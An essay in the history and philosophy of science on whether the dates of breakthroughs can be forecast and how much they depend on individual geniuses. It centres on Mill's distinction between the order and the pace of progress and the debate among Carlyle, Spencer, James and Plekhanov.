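# Forecasting when breakthroughs arrive, and how far individual genius sets the date

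## Order, pace and the role of one person: the basic distinctions

Historians, sociologists and philosophers of science study the timing of breakthroughs. A *breakthrough* is a discovery or invention that later work depends on and that changes what a field can do. Some writers trace breakthroughs mainly to broad conditions, such as the state of knowledge or the number of people working on a problem. Others give more weight to exceptional individuals. If broad conditions fix the dates, someone who measured those conditions might be able to forecast breakthroughs, but perhaps nobody can if a field has to wait for someone like Newton. The answer matters to anyone who plans around future technology, including artificial intelligence.

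Historians now accept that Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each invented calculus, the mathematics of rates of change and of areas under curves, for himself, despite some contact between them. Newton worked out a form of it in 1665 and 1666 but did not publish the method under his own name until 1704. Leibniz set out his own version in Paris, in a manuscript of November 1675. He wrote it before his 1676 visit to London, when John Collins showed him Newton's paper *De analysi* without Newton's knowledge. *The Newton Leibniz Priority Dispute* gives these dates. Leibniz had also met Collins and other English scholars on an earlier trip, and he and Newton exchanged information on their methods before Leibniz published in 1684.

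Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace came closer still. Darwin sketched his theory of natural selection in 1842 and expanded it in 1844. According to the introduction to the *Darwin and Wallace papers* of 1858, Darwin's views stayed the same from 1839 to 1857, and Wallace wrote his essay at Ternate, in present-day Indonesia, in February 1858. Wallace posted the essay to Darwin, who wrote to Charles Lyell on 18 June 1858, "I never saw a more striking coincidence," and added that even Wallace's terms matched his own chapter headings. On 25 June, Darwin wrote to Lyell again that his 1844 sketch already contained everything in Wallace's essay at greater length. Here too the two men had been in touch, and Wallace knew that Darwin was preparing a large work on species and varieties, though not what theory it would contain.

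Neither pair leaves much room for the claim that the idea required one particular person. How far the person mattered to the date is a harder matter, because the answer turns on which person one removes and which date one means. Take Newton away and, if Leibniz did not depend on him, the idea comes some nine years later, while the first publication still falls in 1684. Take Leibniz away and the idea comes no later at all, but the first printed account slips to 1693, when John Wallis published a Newtonian version, or to 1704. (Newton might have published sooner or later without a rival, so a delay of nine to twenty years is a rough guess.)

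The gap between an idea and its public arrival is wider with natural selection. Without Darwin, the idea would have come up to nineteen years later, in Wallace's 1858 essay. The historian Bowler (2013), in *What If Darwin Had Never Existed?*, argues that in a world without Darwin the theory would have developed too late to play a significant role in the social movements that people have since blamed on it. That is hard to reconcile with Wallace's essay unless a theory has to be more than stated before it counts as having arrived. Darwin seems to have thought so. He told Lyell that his originality might be smashed but his book would keep its value, since "all the labour consists in the application of the theory".

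### Four questions in one dispute

People who argue about genius often conflate four questions about an advance: whether it would have come at all, in what form, after which other advances, and when. The answers can differ for the same discovery.

That calculus had two inventors is good evidence that neither was indispensable. It is weaker evidence that calculus was bound to appear in any society, because both men lived in western Europe in the same decades and drew on the same predecessors. The philosopher Ian Hacking thinks the uncertainty lies in which questions people choose to ask. As Martin (2013) describes his view in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, history and culture settle which questions are "live" for scientists. Once scientists have asked a question and obtained an answer from nature, that answer has some claim to be inevitable, but nothing guarantees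 that anyone would have asked the question. Hacking also warns against making inevitability true by definition. If scientists in an alternative science must ask our questions with our instruments and from our assumptions, then of course they will reach our results.

The form a discovery takes is a separate matter. Newton treated quantities as flowing in time and marked their rates of change, which he called fluxions, with dots. Leibniz used the *d* and the long S that students still learn. Some historians regard the two methods as profoundly different and others as translations of each other, so whether both men discovered the same thing depends on how finely one describes it. British mathematicians kept to Newton's notation through the eighteenth century and lost touch with work on the Continent. In the early nineteenth century a group at Cambridge founded the Analytical Society to promote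 Leibniz's notation. Who makes a discovery first can therefore affect how quickly others build on it, even if somebody else would have made it soon afterwards.

The *order of progress* concerns which advances must come before others. A *prerequisite* is an earlier result, tool or concept without which an advance cannot be made. The reference publisher EBSCO lists Bonaventura Cavalieri, Johannes Kepler and Isaac Barrow among the key figures in the creation of calculus, and takes its independent discovery as a sign that earlier work had prepared the mathematicians of the time. Knowing an advance's prerequisites lets a forecaster rule out dates that are too early but not set a latest date, because the prerequisites may all be in place for a year or a century before anybody combines them.

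The wait is a matter of the *pace of progress*, meaning how soon each advance comes, if it comes at all. John Stuart Mill, who called this the "celerity" of progress, thought general laws might govern the order of advances but not their pace. Philosophers of science have mostly found pace the least interesting of the four questions. Martin points out that even the firmest believer in the inevitability of science grants that the Bragg family might have taken up sheep shearing instead of physics, which would have altered the history of X-ray crystallography and with it the discovery of DNA's structure. He classes such facts as "trivial contingency", which changes the route of science but is not evidence about its destination. The label is fair if the question is whether physics had to contain quarks. But the route matters to forecasters, because a thirty-year delay ruins a forecast even when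 the content of science stays the same.

### Causes, rates and delays

*General causes* are conditions that act on a whole society or field: existing knowledge, instruments, money, the number of researchers. For example, the growth of reliable postal services in seventeenth-century Europe let scholars in different countries work on each other's problems. *Special causes* are peculiar to one person, position or occasion, like Collins's decision to show Leibniz a manuscript he had no right to share. The distinction is not sharp. Martin uses the philosopher Howard Sankey's example of continental drift, which geologists took seriously only in the 1950s and 1960s, after the US Navy had begun to pay for research on the ocean floor to support its submarines. Research funding is a general cause, but one navy's interest in one stretch of seabed looks more like a special cause, and a forecaster in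 1930 who had tracked only the number of geologists would have missed it.

A *multiple* is a discovery that two or more people or teams make independently, such as calculus. A *singleton* is a discovery that only one person or team makes, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles completed with Richard Taylor in 1994. Both words describe what happened, so calling a discovery a singleton does not mean that nobody else could have made it. Once a proof is published, other mathematicians stop looking for one, so the record does not show who else would have found one ten years later.

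Two further terms help describe what would have happened if events had gone differently. The *discovery rate* is the chance per year that a discovery not yet made will be made, once its prerequisites exist. At a rate of 5 per cent a year, the chance that someone succeeds within ten years is about 40 per cent (not 50, because each year's chance applies only if nobody has succeeded earlier). More researchers or better instruments can raise the rate. The *replacement delay* is how much later a discovery would have come without the person who made it. For Newton's calculus, it was about nine years, if one counts from his manuscript to Leibniz's.

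All of this presupposes a *specifiable target*, an advance that people can describe well enough beforehand to ask when it will come. The Higgs boson was one, because physicists knew for decades what particle they were after and roughly what sort of machine might find it. Natural selection was not, because although people in 1830 could ask when somebody would explain the origin of species, they could not ask when somebody would propose natural selection without already having the idea themselves.

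### Two senses of contingency

People who stress the role of individuals often say that the history of science is contingent, meaning that it could have gone otherwise. In biology, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould predicted that if the history of life were rewound and run again, it would turn out very differently. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher John Beatty (2006) distinguished two kinds of contingency that Gould argued for. In the *unpredictability* sense, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. In the *causal-dependence* sense, different starting points lead to different outcomes, which can be true even if each starting point fully determines its outcome.

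Causal dependence excludes outcomes that would have been the same from many different starting points. A marble at rest in the bottom of a bowl, for example, could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, and its position does not show where it began. Gould thought evolution was different. Whales have no legs, but they descend from four-legged animals and still carry small remnants of a pelvis, which fish do not. The two senses of contingency are compatible, and Beatty combines them by holding that in a contingent history the earlier states are necessary, or nearly so, for the outcome but not sufficient to bring it about. *Historicity and Explanation* (2019) illustrates his view with a branching path in which events run from A to B1 to C1, but B2 was also a real possibility at A. B1 is then contingent in itself, and C1 is contingent upon B1.

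How contingent an outcome looks also depends on how far back one rewinds. In a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, Beatty describes an experiment by the biologist Richard Lenski and his collaborators, who kept twelve initially identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in identical conditions. The medium contained citrate, which *E. coli* was known to be unable to use. After 30,000 generations no population had evolved the ability to use it, but by 31,500 one had. The team had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they could thaw that population's ancestors from before the change and run its evolution again. The ability arose repeatedly in these replays, whereas only one of the twelve populations had evolved it from the original starting point. This suggested that the lineage had by then become uniquely capable of the last steps, which made the change more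 likely but not certain. Prerequisites may work the same way for discoveries. Once they are in place, an advance that was out of reach becomes possible, though it may still take a long time.

Martin applies Beatty's distinction to science and finds that believers in inevitability readily accept that science is contingent upon some historical facts, but deny that it is contingent in itself. He also describes a weaker kind of unpredictability, which he calls incompleteness, meaning that an outcome is unpredictable *with respect to* some set of causes, though other causes may explain it completely. This kind matters most for predicting dates. Someone who follows only budgets and headcounts may be unable to date a breakthrough that one of the discoverer's colleagues sees coming months ahead.

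These distinctions hold whether or not the universe is deterministic. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, argues, partly against Martin, that the dispute is about whether the different paths history could have taken converge or spread apart, and that either is possible in a deterministic world or in one with real chance. To cover dates, his account also needs to include timing, because histories that converge on the same science may reach it decades apart. Someone can therefore be sure that an advance is coming and have very little idea when.

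### Dependence on a person without surprise, and surprise without a person

Two invented cases show that Beatty's senses can apply separately. Suppose that only one scholar can read a dead script. A hundred tablets survive, and historians need translations of all of them to reconstruct the writers' calendar. She has translated eighty, at a steady ten a year, and if she stopped, training a successor would take twenty years. The date of the full translation depends almost entirely on her, so she is a special cause if anything is. The date is also easy to forecast, because at her current pace she will finish in two years, with a small allowance for illness or death.

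Suppose that a thousand laboratories are testing compounds more or less at random in search of one with some valuable property, and that each has a one in ten thousand chance of finding it in any year. Together they have just under a 10 per cent chance of finding it in a given year. Closing any one of them would lengthen the average wait of about ten years by only about four days. Yet a forecaster who knew all these numbers could say only that there is a one-in-ten chance of success within roughly the first year and a one-in-ten chance of waiting more than 23 years. The date is very uncertain even though the general causes are fully known and no genius is involved.

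The translator's case depends on a particular person, yet its outcome is almost entirely predictable. With the laboratories, the date is hard to predict even though it hardly depends on who works in them. So even if a breakthrough needed its discoverer, someone might still have been able to forecast it, and knowing that anyone might have made it does not tell us when it would arrive. General causes do affect how wide the uncertainty is. With ten thousand laboratories instead of a thousand, the range would shrink from between one and 23 years to between about five weeks and a little over two years.

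### What a forecast of a date is

A forecast of a date is a probability for each period in which the advance might come, together with a probability that it never comes. A single year, which is what people usually ask for, is at best a summary of such a spread. "Never" needs its own entry because a target can turn out to be impossible, or people can give up on it. Suppose that in the laboratory case there is a one-in-five chance that no compound with the property exists, and that the search otherwise continues at the same rate. The forecast is then:

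| Period | Probability |
|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 31% |
| 5 to 10 years | 19% |
| 10 to 20 years | 19% |
| After 20 years | 11% |
| Never | 20% |

The last row, the chance that the compound does not exist, changes the others. If the compound exists, there is a 50 per cent chance of finding it within about seven years. Including the chance that it does not exist extends that period to nearly ten years. Two forecasters with identical views can therefore publish dates about three years apart because one has left out that chance. After ten years without success, the chance that the compound does not exist rises from 20 per cent to about 40.

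## Mill's argument: laws for the order of progress, none for its pace

The forecast for the laboratories relied on a known chance of success per year. In *A System of Logic*, a treatise on evidence and scientific method, John Stuart Mill argued that nobody can count on such regularity in the progress of humanity as a whole. He accepted laws for the order of advances only to a certain extent, and he doubted that laws could determine how fast advances come, or whether they come at all. The last part of the treatise, Book VI, is about whether the study of society can be a science.

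Mill first published the *Logic* in 1843 but added the argument about pace in 1862. It appears in chapter XI of Book VI, all of which the editor's notes in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume VIII* mark as an addition of that year. (In the editions from 1843 to 1856, chapter XI was what is now chapter XII.) Book VI had drawn on Continental thinkers from the start. *J. S. Mill and Historical Relativism* (2021) lists Samuel Taylor Coleridge, the followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon, and the philosopher Auguste Comte as sources of Mill's science of history. Then Henry Thomas Buckle published the two volumes of his *History of Civilization in England*, in 1857 and 1861, and the public in England also began to argue about whether history follows laws. Mill agreed with Buckle that it does, but much of the new chapter warns readers not to conclude, as many of them were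 doing, that individuals therefore make little difference.

### Why murder totals hold steady

Buckle's best evidence was statistical. In any large country, the number of murders in proportion to the population varied little from year to year, even though murder seems to depend on individual character as much as any act can. The share of murders committed with each kind of weapon was also stable. The post offices of London and Paris found a similar regularity in letters posted without an address, and Buckle concluded that one could predict how many people would forget the address in the coming year.

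In Mill's explanation of the steadiness, general causes, such as a country's education, morals and economy, combine with special ones, such as temperament, parentage, companions and temptations. A large population contains nearly every combination of special causes, so their effects on the total balance out, leaving the effect of the general causes. This requires observations broad enough to cover the full variety of special causes, over a period short enough for the general causes to stay the same. A single year does not quite meet either condition. Mill suggests that the total might shift because of more vigorous policing, political or religious excitement, or a notorious incident that preys on people's imaginations.

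Mill gives no arithmetic, but a simple calculation shows how much predictability depends on the number of events. If murders occur independently of each other, a year's count typically differs from the average by about the square root of that average. A country that averages 400 murders a year will usually be within about 20 of that figure, or 5 per cent. A village that averages one murder in 25 years will have none in about 96 years out of a hundred, and its average barely helps to predict when the next one will come.

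Mill thought it absurd to conclude from the steady totals, as some readers did, that if one murderer had held back, somebody else would have had to kill in his place to make up the number. In any single murder, the special causes are usually much more powerful than the general ones. They drop out of the total only because it covers so many cases, so the total doesn't show how strong they are. In the same way, even if a society produces a steady number of inventions a year, that is no evidence that somebody else would have made a particular invention if its inventor had died young.

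The steadiness is also local, since the totals differ widely between countries or ages. As Mill read him, Buckle had inferred, or let readers suppose he inferred, from the nearly constant crime figures that moral qualities count for little in progress. Mill answered that the figures came from narrow areas over a few successive years, too short a time for the morals of a whole population to change much. For the same reason, a steady rate of discovery measured in one country over thirty years might not hold in another country or century.

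Mill considered two essays on the study of history by the lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen the soundest work to come out of the controversy, but the two men disagreed about the figures. Mill took the steady totals as confirmation that causes govern what people do. Stephen held, in *The Study of History. II* (1861), that statistics prove nothing about the causes of human action and merely put an observer's expectations into numbers. Stephen seems to have the stronger case, since pure chance would also produce steady totals. A million tosses of a fair coin, for example, come out very close to half a million heads. But this does little damage to Mill's argument about pace, which depends on special causes cancelling out in large numbers and failing to cancel in small ones. That happens whether or not each human act has a sufficient cause.

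### Why exceptional people do not cancel out

Mill argued that laws of history do not make individual effort useless. People who believed in such laws often believed that individuals could do little to alter history's course, but Mill thought this confused causation with fatalism. He gave the example of drownings at sea, whose number is about the same every year. A passenger in a storm would be wrong to conclude that trying to save himself was useless, because the efforts of shipwrecked people are among the causes of that number. If they all stopped trying, more would drown. In the same way, the efforts of thinkers and governments are among the causes of progress.

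This shows only that efforts matter in total. One passenger's struggle hardly changes the yearly figure, and a follower of Buckle could say that one thinker's work hardly changes the course of knowledge. Mill's reply, on which the rest of his case depends, is that differences among ordinary people neutralise each other on a large scale, but "exceptional individuals in important positions do not in any given age neutralise one another". Martin Luther's age, for example, had no second man with equal powers and opposite convictions to balance him. Mill also suggests that general causes may be unable to produce their effects without the decisions of such people.

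Mill grants that the effects of even great individuals would cancel out over a long enough time. A great historical character may make a difference for several thousand years but will very probably make none after fifty million. (The notes in the Collected Works show that the text read "may make no difference" until 1868 and that Mill changed "may" to "will" in 1872.) But nobody can observe an average over fifty million years, and the next thousand years, which matter more to us, are too short for these effects to cancel out. In that time, the combinations of great people and favourable circumstances will be, to us, purely accidental.

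If people of this kind appear about once a century, independently of each other, the square-root rule implies that a thousand years would bring ten of them on average, with a typical deviation of about three. A forecaster could easily be wrong by a third. Fifty million years would bring half a million, with a typical deviation of little more than a tenth of one per cent. But the murder figures were steady only because general causes had hardly changed, and no society will stay the same for fifty million years. So no period is both long enough to include a great many exceptional people and short enough for the general causes to stay the same. This supports Mill's conclusion better than his own remark that nobody can wait so long.

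Mill used "accidental" to mean unpredictable to anyone who knows only the general causes, which Martin calls incompleteness. He did not mean uncaused, since he held that every human action has causes. But Mill overstated the point when he wrote that whatever depends on an individual's peculiarities and position is necessarily impossible to foresee. A forecaster who knows the translator of the dead script and her working habits can predict fairly well when she will translate the last tablet. Mill's claim is more plausible for people who are not yet born or not yet at work, and he goes on to say that nobody can foresee their arrival.

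### Sunlight on the hilltops

Mill directed his sharpest criticism at the historian Thomas Babington Macaulay, who had treated great minds as nearly irrelevant in an early essay on the poet John Dryden. In the essay, an unsigned review for the *Edinburgh Review* reprinted in volume 2 of *Miscellaneous Writings and Speeches*, Macaulay supposed that each great addition to human knowledge would soon have come anyway. "Without Copernicus we should have been Copernicans," he wrote, and America would have been discovered without Columbus. He compared differences of intellect to mountains and valleys, which are so small beside the globe that calculations of its great revolutions can ignore them. He also compared the highest minds to hilltops, which the rising sun lights first, because they discover truth only a little before the multitude sees it.

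Mill took the image literally in order to refute it. The sun rises just as early on a plain with no hill beside it, so by this comparison the world would have had Newton's system equally soon without Newton. Mill agreed that this would follow if truths rose by themselves, as the sun does, but he argued that they take human effort to bring up. In his version of the image, eminent people climb the hill and call forth the light, and if nobody had ever climbed it, the plain might have stayed dark. He thought that without Newton, the world would have had to wait for "another Newton, or his equivalent".

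Mill's reply is a little unfair to Macaulay, who wrote that great minds catch *and reflect* the light, and that without them it must become visible to those below "in a short time". On that reading, great minds do bring the light to those below somewhat early. Macaulay claimed that the replacement delay is short, and Mill answered as though he had claimed it is zero. They disagreed about the length of the delay, which neither had measured.

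Mill's claim about Newton is also hard to test. Leibniz developed the calculus about nine years after Newton, but Mill could answer that Leibniz was Newton's equal. If making the discovery is what qualifies somebody as Newton's equal, Mill has said only that a discovery has to wait for a discoverer. To say more, he would need a measure of ability that does not depend on the discovery, and an estimate of how many people in a generation reach that level. His other examples are even weaker. He writes that few people will doubt that there would have been no philosophy for two thousand years without Socrates, Plato and Aristotle, and no Christianity without Christ and St Paul. The claim about philosophy is a guess about an enormous delay. The claim about Christianity may well be true, but Christianity is defined partly by its founder, so it is poor evidence about gravity, which anybody could investigate.

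Mill then concedes that several of Newton's successors, each inferior to him in genius, might have done his work in successive steps, though he adds that even the least of those steps required a man of great intellectual superiority. This matters for forecasting because the date of an advance is much easier to predict when the work is divided into steps. If an advance needs a single great mind and has an average wait of forty years at a constant discovery rate, the wait has an 80 per cent chance of falling between 4 and 92 years. If the same advance takes ten steps that must follow each other, each with an average wait of four years, the average total is still forty years, but the 80 per cent range narrows to between 25 and 57. Dividing the work might also make the advance come sooner, because more people are capable of a small step than of a large one.

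Mill's view lies between Thomas Carlyle's worship of heroes and Herbert Spencer's dismissal of them, which William James later attacked. Unlike most others in that debate, Mill gave individuals a different weight in explaining the order of progress than in explaining its pace.

### What has to come before what

Mill argues that great individuals can bring the next step in progress sooner but have much less influence over the order of the steps, because some discoveries and inventions depend on earlier ones, and some social improvements can only follow others. A genius who arrives before the prerequisites will have to find them first or turn to something else. Mill attributes this necessary order to the general laws of human nature and the constitution of the human mind, so he seems to have been thinking of what people can learn, and in what sequence, as well as the logic of each subject.

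However, prerequisites usually leave the order partly open. If advance A must come before B, C and D, but those three do not depend on each other, they can follow A in six different orders, and one person's taste may decide which order occurs. It is also hard to identify real prerequisites, because A coming before B once does not show that nobody could have reached B without A.

Mill had doubts about laws for the order of progress. He wanted any generalisation about the succession of social states to be very flexible, and said that people still understood little about how far social development can vary, or how far the development of animals can. Different peoples had developed in different ways, and he thought the characters of their great thinkers and organisers might be among the reasons. He asked who could tell how much Chinese history owed to the individuality of Confucius, or Spartan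 history to that of the lawgiver Lycurgus. So in Mill's account individuals also influence the order of progress, although "much less" than they influence its pace.

The most ambitious law of order that Mill accepted was Comte's, which holds that people explain each kind of phenomenon first by supernatural agents, then by abstractions such as a "vital force", and finally by scientific laws. In a note of 1862, Mill defended this sequence against critics who he thought had misunderstood it. Stephen called the necessity of the three stages only an assertion, true or false. Karl Popper later attacked the whole idea of laws of succession. Mill's case for the order of discoveries does not depend on Comte's stages, because it requires only that some discoveries cannot be made before others.

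Mill ruled out generalisations about the pace of progress only for the human species as a whole. For the small part of humanity that had made continuous progress in historical times, he allowed "some very precarious approximate generalisations" drawn from its special position and history. Most of the breakthroughs that people now try to forecast would occur in societies covered by this exception, so a forecaster who extends a trend with suitably wide margins is not contradicting him.

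### The forecast Mill allows

Mill thought a science of history could forecast some things. It could trace the general causes that had brought a society into a state in which a great person, if one appeared, could influence it. If that state lasts, he wrote, experience makes it tolerably certain that the great person will appear "in a longer or shorter period", provided that general circumstances are compatible with such a person's existence, which Mill observed they very often are not. He also quoted with approval Stephen's rule that historical science authorises only conditional predictions. In Stephen's example, the Roman republic would have become a military despotism even if Julius Caesar had never lived, but Gaul might then never have become a Roman province.

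In 1865 Mill named Buckle among the writers who had overrated general causes. He then heard from a friend of Buckle's, George Capel, and in 1868 added a footnote reporting Capel's defence that Buckle had meant only that the greatest men cannot bring about great changes unless the circumstances of the age have prepared people's minds for them. Mill commented that nobody thinks of denying this. If Capel was right, Mill and Buckle agreed that a great person needs a prepared society, and the open question was how long a prepared society has to wait for one.

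Mill barely addresses that question when he writes "a longer or shorter period". At a discovery rate of 5 per cent a year, the chance of success within sixty years is about 95 per cent; at 0.1 per cent a year, it is about 6 per cent. Success is practically certain at either rate if the prepared state lasts for ever, so Mill's forecast would be equally true of both societies.

Mill could doubt that progress would take place at all because prepared states do not last forever. If a discovery has a 1 per cent chance of being made each year, and war or censorship has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending the prepared state for good, the chance that the discovery is ever made is only about one half. If the discovery rate is 5 per cent and the danger is the same, the chance is about five in six. A slower search is therefore less likely to succeed, because there is more time for something to end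 it. Mill's own example was ancient Greece, where the future of civilisation had depended on the survival of a single town, or of a country scarcely larger than Yorkshire. He thought the Greeks would not have defeated the Persian fleet at Salamis without the Athenian commander Themistocles.

This forecast is in some tension with the claim that pace has no laws. Mill says that *experience* makes the great person's arrival tolerably certain. That experience must come from earlier societies that were ready for such a person and eventually got one after some number of years. Anyone with a record of those waits could estimate a rate. Mill might fairly reply that the cases are few, that they differ too much for an average to mean anything, and that historians recognise a society as prepared mainly because the great person later appeared there. The last point is serious, because the record would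 then leave out prepared societies in which nobody came. Still, these are reasons to forecast a very wide range of dates rather than to make no forecast.

### When able people become numerous

In Mill's account of murder, special causes cancel out when there are enough cases. This suggests an objection to his account of genius. If thousands of people can advance a field, rather than one a century, their peculiarities should also cancel out, and progress should come at a regular pace. The objection is more plausible because Mill concedes that several lesser minds might have done Newton's work.

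In the fourth section of the chapter, Mill partly concedes this point. He writes that Greece was the most extreme example in history of dependence on individuals, and that neither accidents nor personal character can ever be so vital again. Following Comte, he holds that as humanity grows older and more civilised, the influence of past generations on the present one, and of humanity as a whole on each of its members, increasingly outweighs other forces. Personal qualities can always alter events, he argues, but the general course of history departs less and less from "a certain and preappointed track". He concludes that a science of history is always becoming more possible, both because people study history better and because history itself becomes easier to study.

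Taken strictly, Comte's claim as Mill reports it covers where humanity goes and in what order, not when, so a reader could accept it and still believe that nobody can forecast dates. But the reasons behind the claim apply to dates too. If each individual matters less, then losing one delays progress less, and the time before each advance depends more on conditions that a forecaster can measure.

How far this goes depends on whether pace means the number of advances a field makes in ten years or the date of a particular one. The murder figures can be used to predict how many killings there will be, but not when any given person will be killed. Likewise, a field could steadily produce 400 notable results a year while the date of the one result everybody wants stays very uncertain. Adding researchers makes that date less uncertain too, as it did when ten thousand laboratories replaced a thousand,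 but only if many of them are capable of getting the result. If only one researcher in ten thousand is, the rest of a field of ten thousand does not make the date more predictable. Mill's own estimate of how uneven the results of effort are supports this point. He thought that nine out of ten well-meant things done by people ahead of their time have no material effect, while the tenth has effects twenty times greater than anyone would have dreamed of predicting.

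Positions of power are a further obstacle to predicting the pace of progress, because their number does not grow with the number of able people. A country may have a thousand times as many scientists as it had a century ago and still have one head of government, who can cut all their budgets on the same day. Such a decision is a special cause, but it acts as a general cause on everyone below, so adding more scientists does not average it out. Mill, who paired the peculiarities of individuals with "the accident of the positions they hold", wrote at length about governments for this reason. He credited about half a century of comparatively enlightened rule in eighteenth-century Spain, under Charles III and his minister Aranda, with reversing the country's intellectual decline, although it could not cure Spain's deeper faults.

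A growing number of able people therefore limits Mill's asymmetry between order and pace without removing it. The asymmetry is strongest where very few people can take the next step, or where one office decides whether anybody may try. Both conditions can occur in a modern field as well as in an ancient city. The asymmetry is weakest where thousands of people are able and free to try, because Mill's own reasoning about murder then favours a regular pace, provided the general causes stay constant or change predictably. This condition is hard to meet, because a rapid increase in the number of able people is itself a change in the general causes.

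## Exceptional individuals or general causes: the main positions

Unlike Mill, most writers on great men asked only whether such people make a difference. They often failed to distinguish whether an advance happens at all, what form it takes, the order in which advances come, and when each arrives, and several of these writers disagree less than they thought.

### Where great people come from

Thomas Carlyle, in *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History* (1841), called the history of human accomplishment "at bottom the history of the great men who have worked here". His best argument is that some ages had badly needed a great man, had not found one, and had gone to ruin. He was answering critics of his day who held that a great man was a product of his time and appeared because the age needed him. Carlyle compared an ordinary age to dry fuel and the great man to the lightning that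 sets it alight. On this view, the great man determines both whether a change comes and when, since the fuel may lie ready for any length of time. But Carlyle's heroes are a god, a prophet, poets, priests, men of letters and rulers, and none is a scientist. Nobody but Dante would have written Dante's poems, but two people can find the same law of nature, so the argument applies poorly to discoveries.

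In *Is There a Social Science?*, a chapter of *The Study of Sociology*, Herbert Spencer (1873) argued that a great man, unless he is a miracle, is a product of his society, like its language and institutions: "Before he can re-make his society, his society must make him." Part of this argument rested on race, since Spencer thought a Newton could not be born among peoples he ranked as primitive. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber (1917) later objected in *The Superorganic* that nobody had produced any evidence for such views about race.

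Spencer's second argument is that even if great people could be born anywhere, they could do little without what others had built up. James Watt could not have made his steam engine in a tribe that did not know about iron, or in England before there were lathes. Pierre-Simon Laplace could not have written his treatise on the motions of the planets without mathematics that went back to the Egyptians. This is a strong argument that some advances must come before others, but Spencer did not show that a society with iron and lathes must soon produce someone like Watt.

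Spencer cared about the role of great men because he wanted a science of society. In *Aristocracy and Evolution*, W. H. Mallock summarised his argument: progress would be unpredictable if it depended on people whose appearance nobody could predict. But the science Spencer promised was imprecise. When the historian James Anthony Froude objected that historical events never repeat themselves, Spencer compared his science to the study of the weather. One can be sure that the coming summer will be warmer than the past winter and that autumn will bring extra wind from the south-west, although the gales "may come early or may come late". Forecasts this imprecise might not identify even the decade in which a breakthrough will arrive.

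William James, in his 1880 lecture *Great Men and their Environment*, accused Spencer of looking for causes in the wrong place. He gave the example of a boy who kills a sparrow with a stone. The Milky Way is among the conditions of the sparrow's death, since without it the boy might not have been standing there, but anyone who wants to punish the culprit should still look for the boy. James based his own account on Darwin's distinction between the causes that produce a variation in an animal and those that preserve it. Tall trees help preserve a giraffe born with a long neck, but they do not cause it to be born that way. Similarly, James held that hidden physiological accidents produce a genius, whom society mainly adopts or rejects, so a social theorist has to take geniuses as given. He agreed with Spencer that not every genius suits every age, and said that Mill would have died unknown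 in the tenth century.

James's examples concern how and when a change happens more than whether it happens. He thought one could have predicted long beforehand that Italy and Germany would reach a stable unity if somebody succeeded in starting the process. But in his view it was unpredictable that one dominant state in each country would subordinate the rest instead of forming a federation with them, because that depended on Napoleon III, Bismarck and Cavour all holding power at the same moment. He also wrote that the American reform movement of his day would make more progress in one year with the right leader than in ten without one. He offered no measurement, but if he was even roughly right, a forecast of when the movement would succeed, made without knowing whether a leader would appear, could be wrong by a factor of ten.

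Spencer and James both compared the exceptional individual to a trigger, but they drew opposite conclusions. Spencer imagined someone who marvels at a grain of detonating powder because it fires a cannon and sinks a ship, and who forgets the main charge, the shell and the cannon. James pointed out that a small stimulus to a frog's nerve can release seventy thousand times as much work from the muscle, and he said of whole nations that the best wood-pile will not blaze until somebody applies a torch. Spencer is right about where the force comes from, but predicting when the cannon will fire requires knowing about the grain.

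Two followers of Spencer answered James in the *Atlantic Monthly* in 1881. One was Grant Allen, a science writer who had earlier attributed the differences between nations solely to their physical surroundings. James had asked him why, in that case, the Phoenicians did not surpass the Greeks in intelligence. In an essay in *The Will to Believe and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy*, James recounts Allen's reply that great people differ only slightly from the rest of their nation, so a philosophy of history can neglect them, as an engineer neglects one better piece of coal in a locomotive. James answered that what everybody shares is already settled, and that change begins in the small differences.

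Three years later, in *Idiosyncrasy* (1884), Allen argued that everything in a person's mind must have been present in his ancestors. But he granted that each person's particular mixture of ancestral traits is very unlikely to have occurred before or to occur again. This is a problem for forecasting when a particular kind of mind will appear.

John Fiske, the other follower, was more conciliatory. He accepted that nobody can explain why a genius is born in one family and not another, but argued that Spencer's sociology did not need to explain it, because it looks for what many societies have in common. If so, Spencer was explaining the kinds of change societies go through, while James was explaining why one society changed in a particular way at a given time.

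### Why great talents come in clusters

Some periods, such as the Italian Renaissance, had many remarkable people at once. James attributed this largely to chance. He argued that a great age needs several geniuses in quick succession, and that great ages are rare because this coincidence is much less likely than the appearance of any one genius. He allowed that an exciting period also gives opportunities to talented people who would otherwise have had none, but he thought an unusual number of geniuses must first appear by luck to start it.

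The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov, in an 1898 essay on the role of the individual in history, thought that talents appear wherever social conditions favour them. He cited the novelist Stendhal's observation that a man born in 1477 could have been a contemporary of nearly all the great Italian painters. Kroeber argued that the Athenians' inborn abilities cannot have changed much between 550 and 450 BC, while their achievements changed enormously, so the cause must lie in their civilisation. He thought that genius is born with regular frequency in every large group, and that a hundred Aristotles among cave-dwellers would have done less for science than "a dozen plodding mediocrities in the twentieth century".

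A rough calculation suggests that clusters of talent alone do not settle the matter. Suppose that talents of the first rank appear in a country at random, one every 25 years on average. Only about four quarter-centuries in a thousand would then have five or more. But a historian who looked through forty countries over 25 centuries would be searching four thousand quarter-centuries, and would expect to find about fifteen such clusters by luck. Talent that appears soon after an identifiable change in conditions is stronger evidence. Plekhanov gives the good example of the French Revolution, which opened high command to men without noble birth. In 1789, several of the later commanders of the French armies were sergeants or junior officers, while Lannes was a dyer, Jourdan a pedlar and Brune a compositor. If the old order had lasted, nobody would have known they could lead armies.

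The example supports the view that general causes explain how much talent a society uses. It also suggests that more people can do a difficult job than have ever had the chance to try. That makes a substitute for any one of them more likely, but the example doesn't show how soon the substitute would act.

### The vacant place

Plekhanov thought that people overrate individuals because of "a sort of optical illusion". When Napoleon took power in 1799, he shut out every other general who might have taken it. Politicians had considered several others before him, and their first choice had died in battle. Napoleon seems unique because the others never got the chance to show what they could do, and people mistake the public demand for order, which would have carried a rival to power, for his personal power. Thinkers shut each other out much more rarely, but Plekhanov thought the same illusion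 applied to them. Once A has solved a problem, B turns to something else, and later readers forget that B, C or D might have solved it if A had died.

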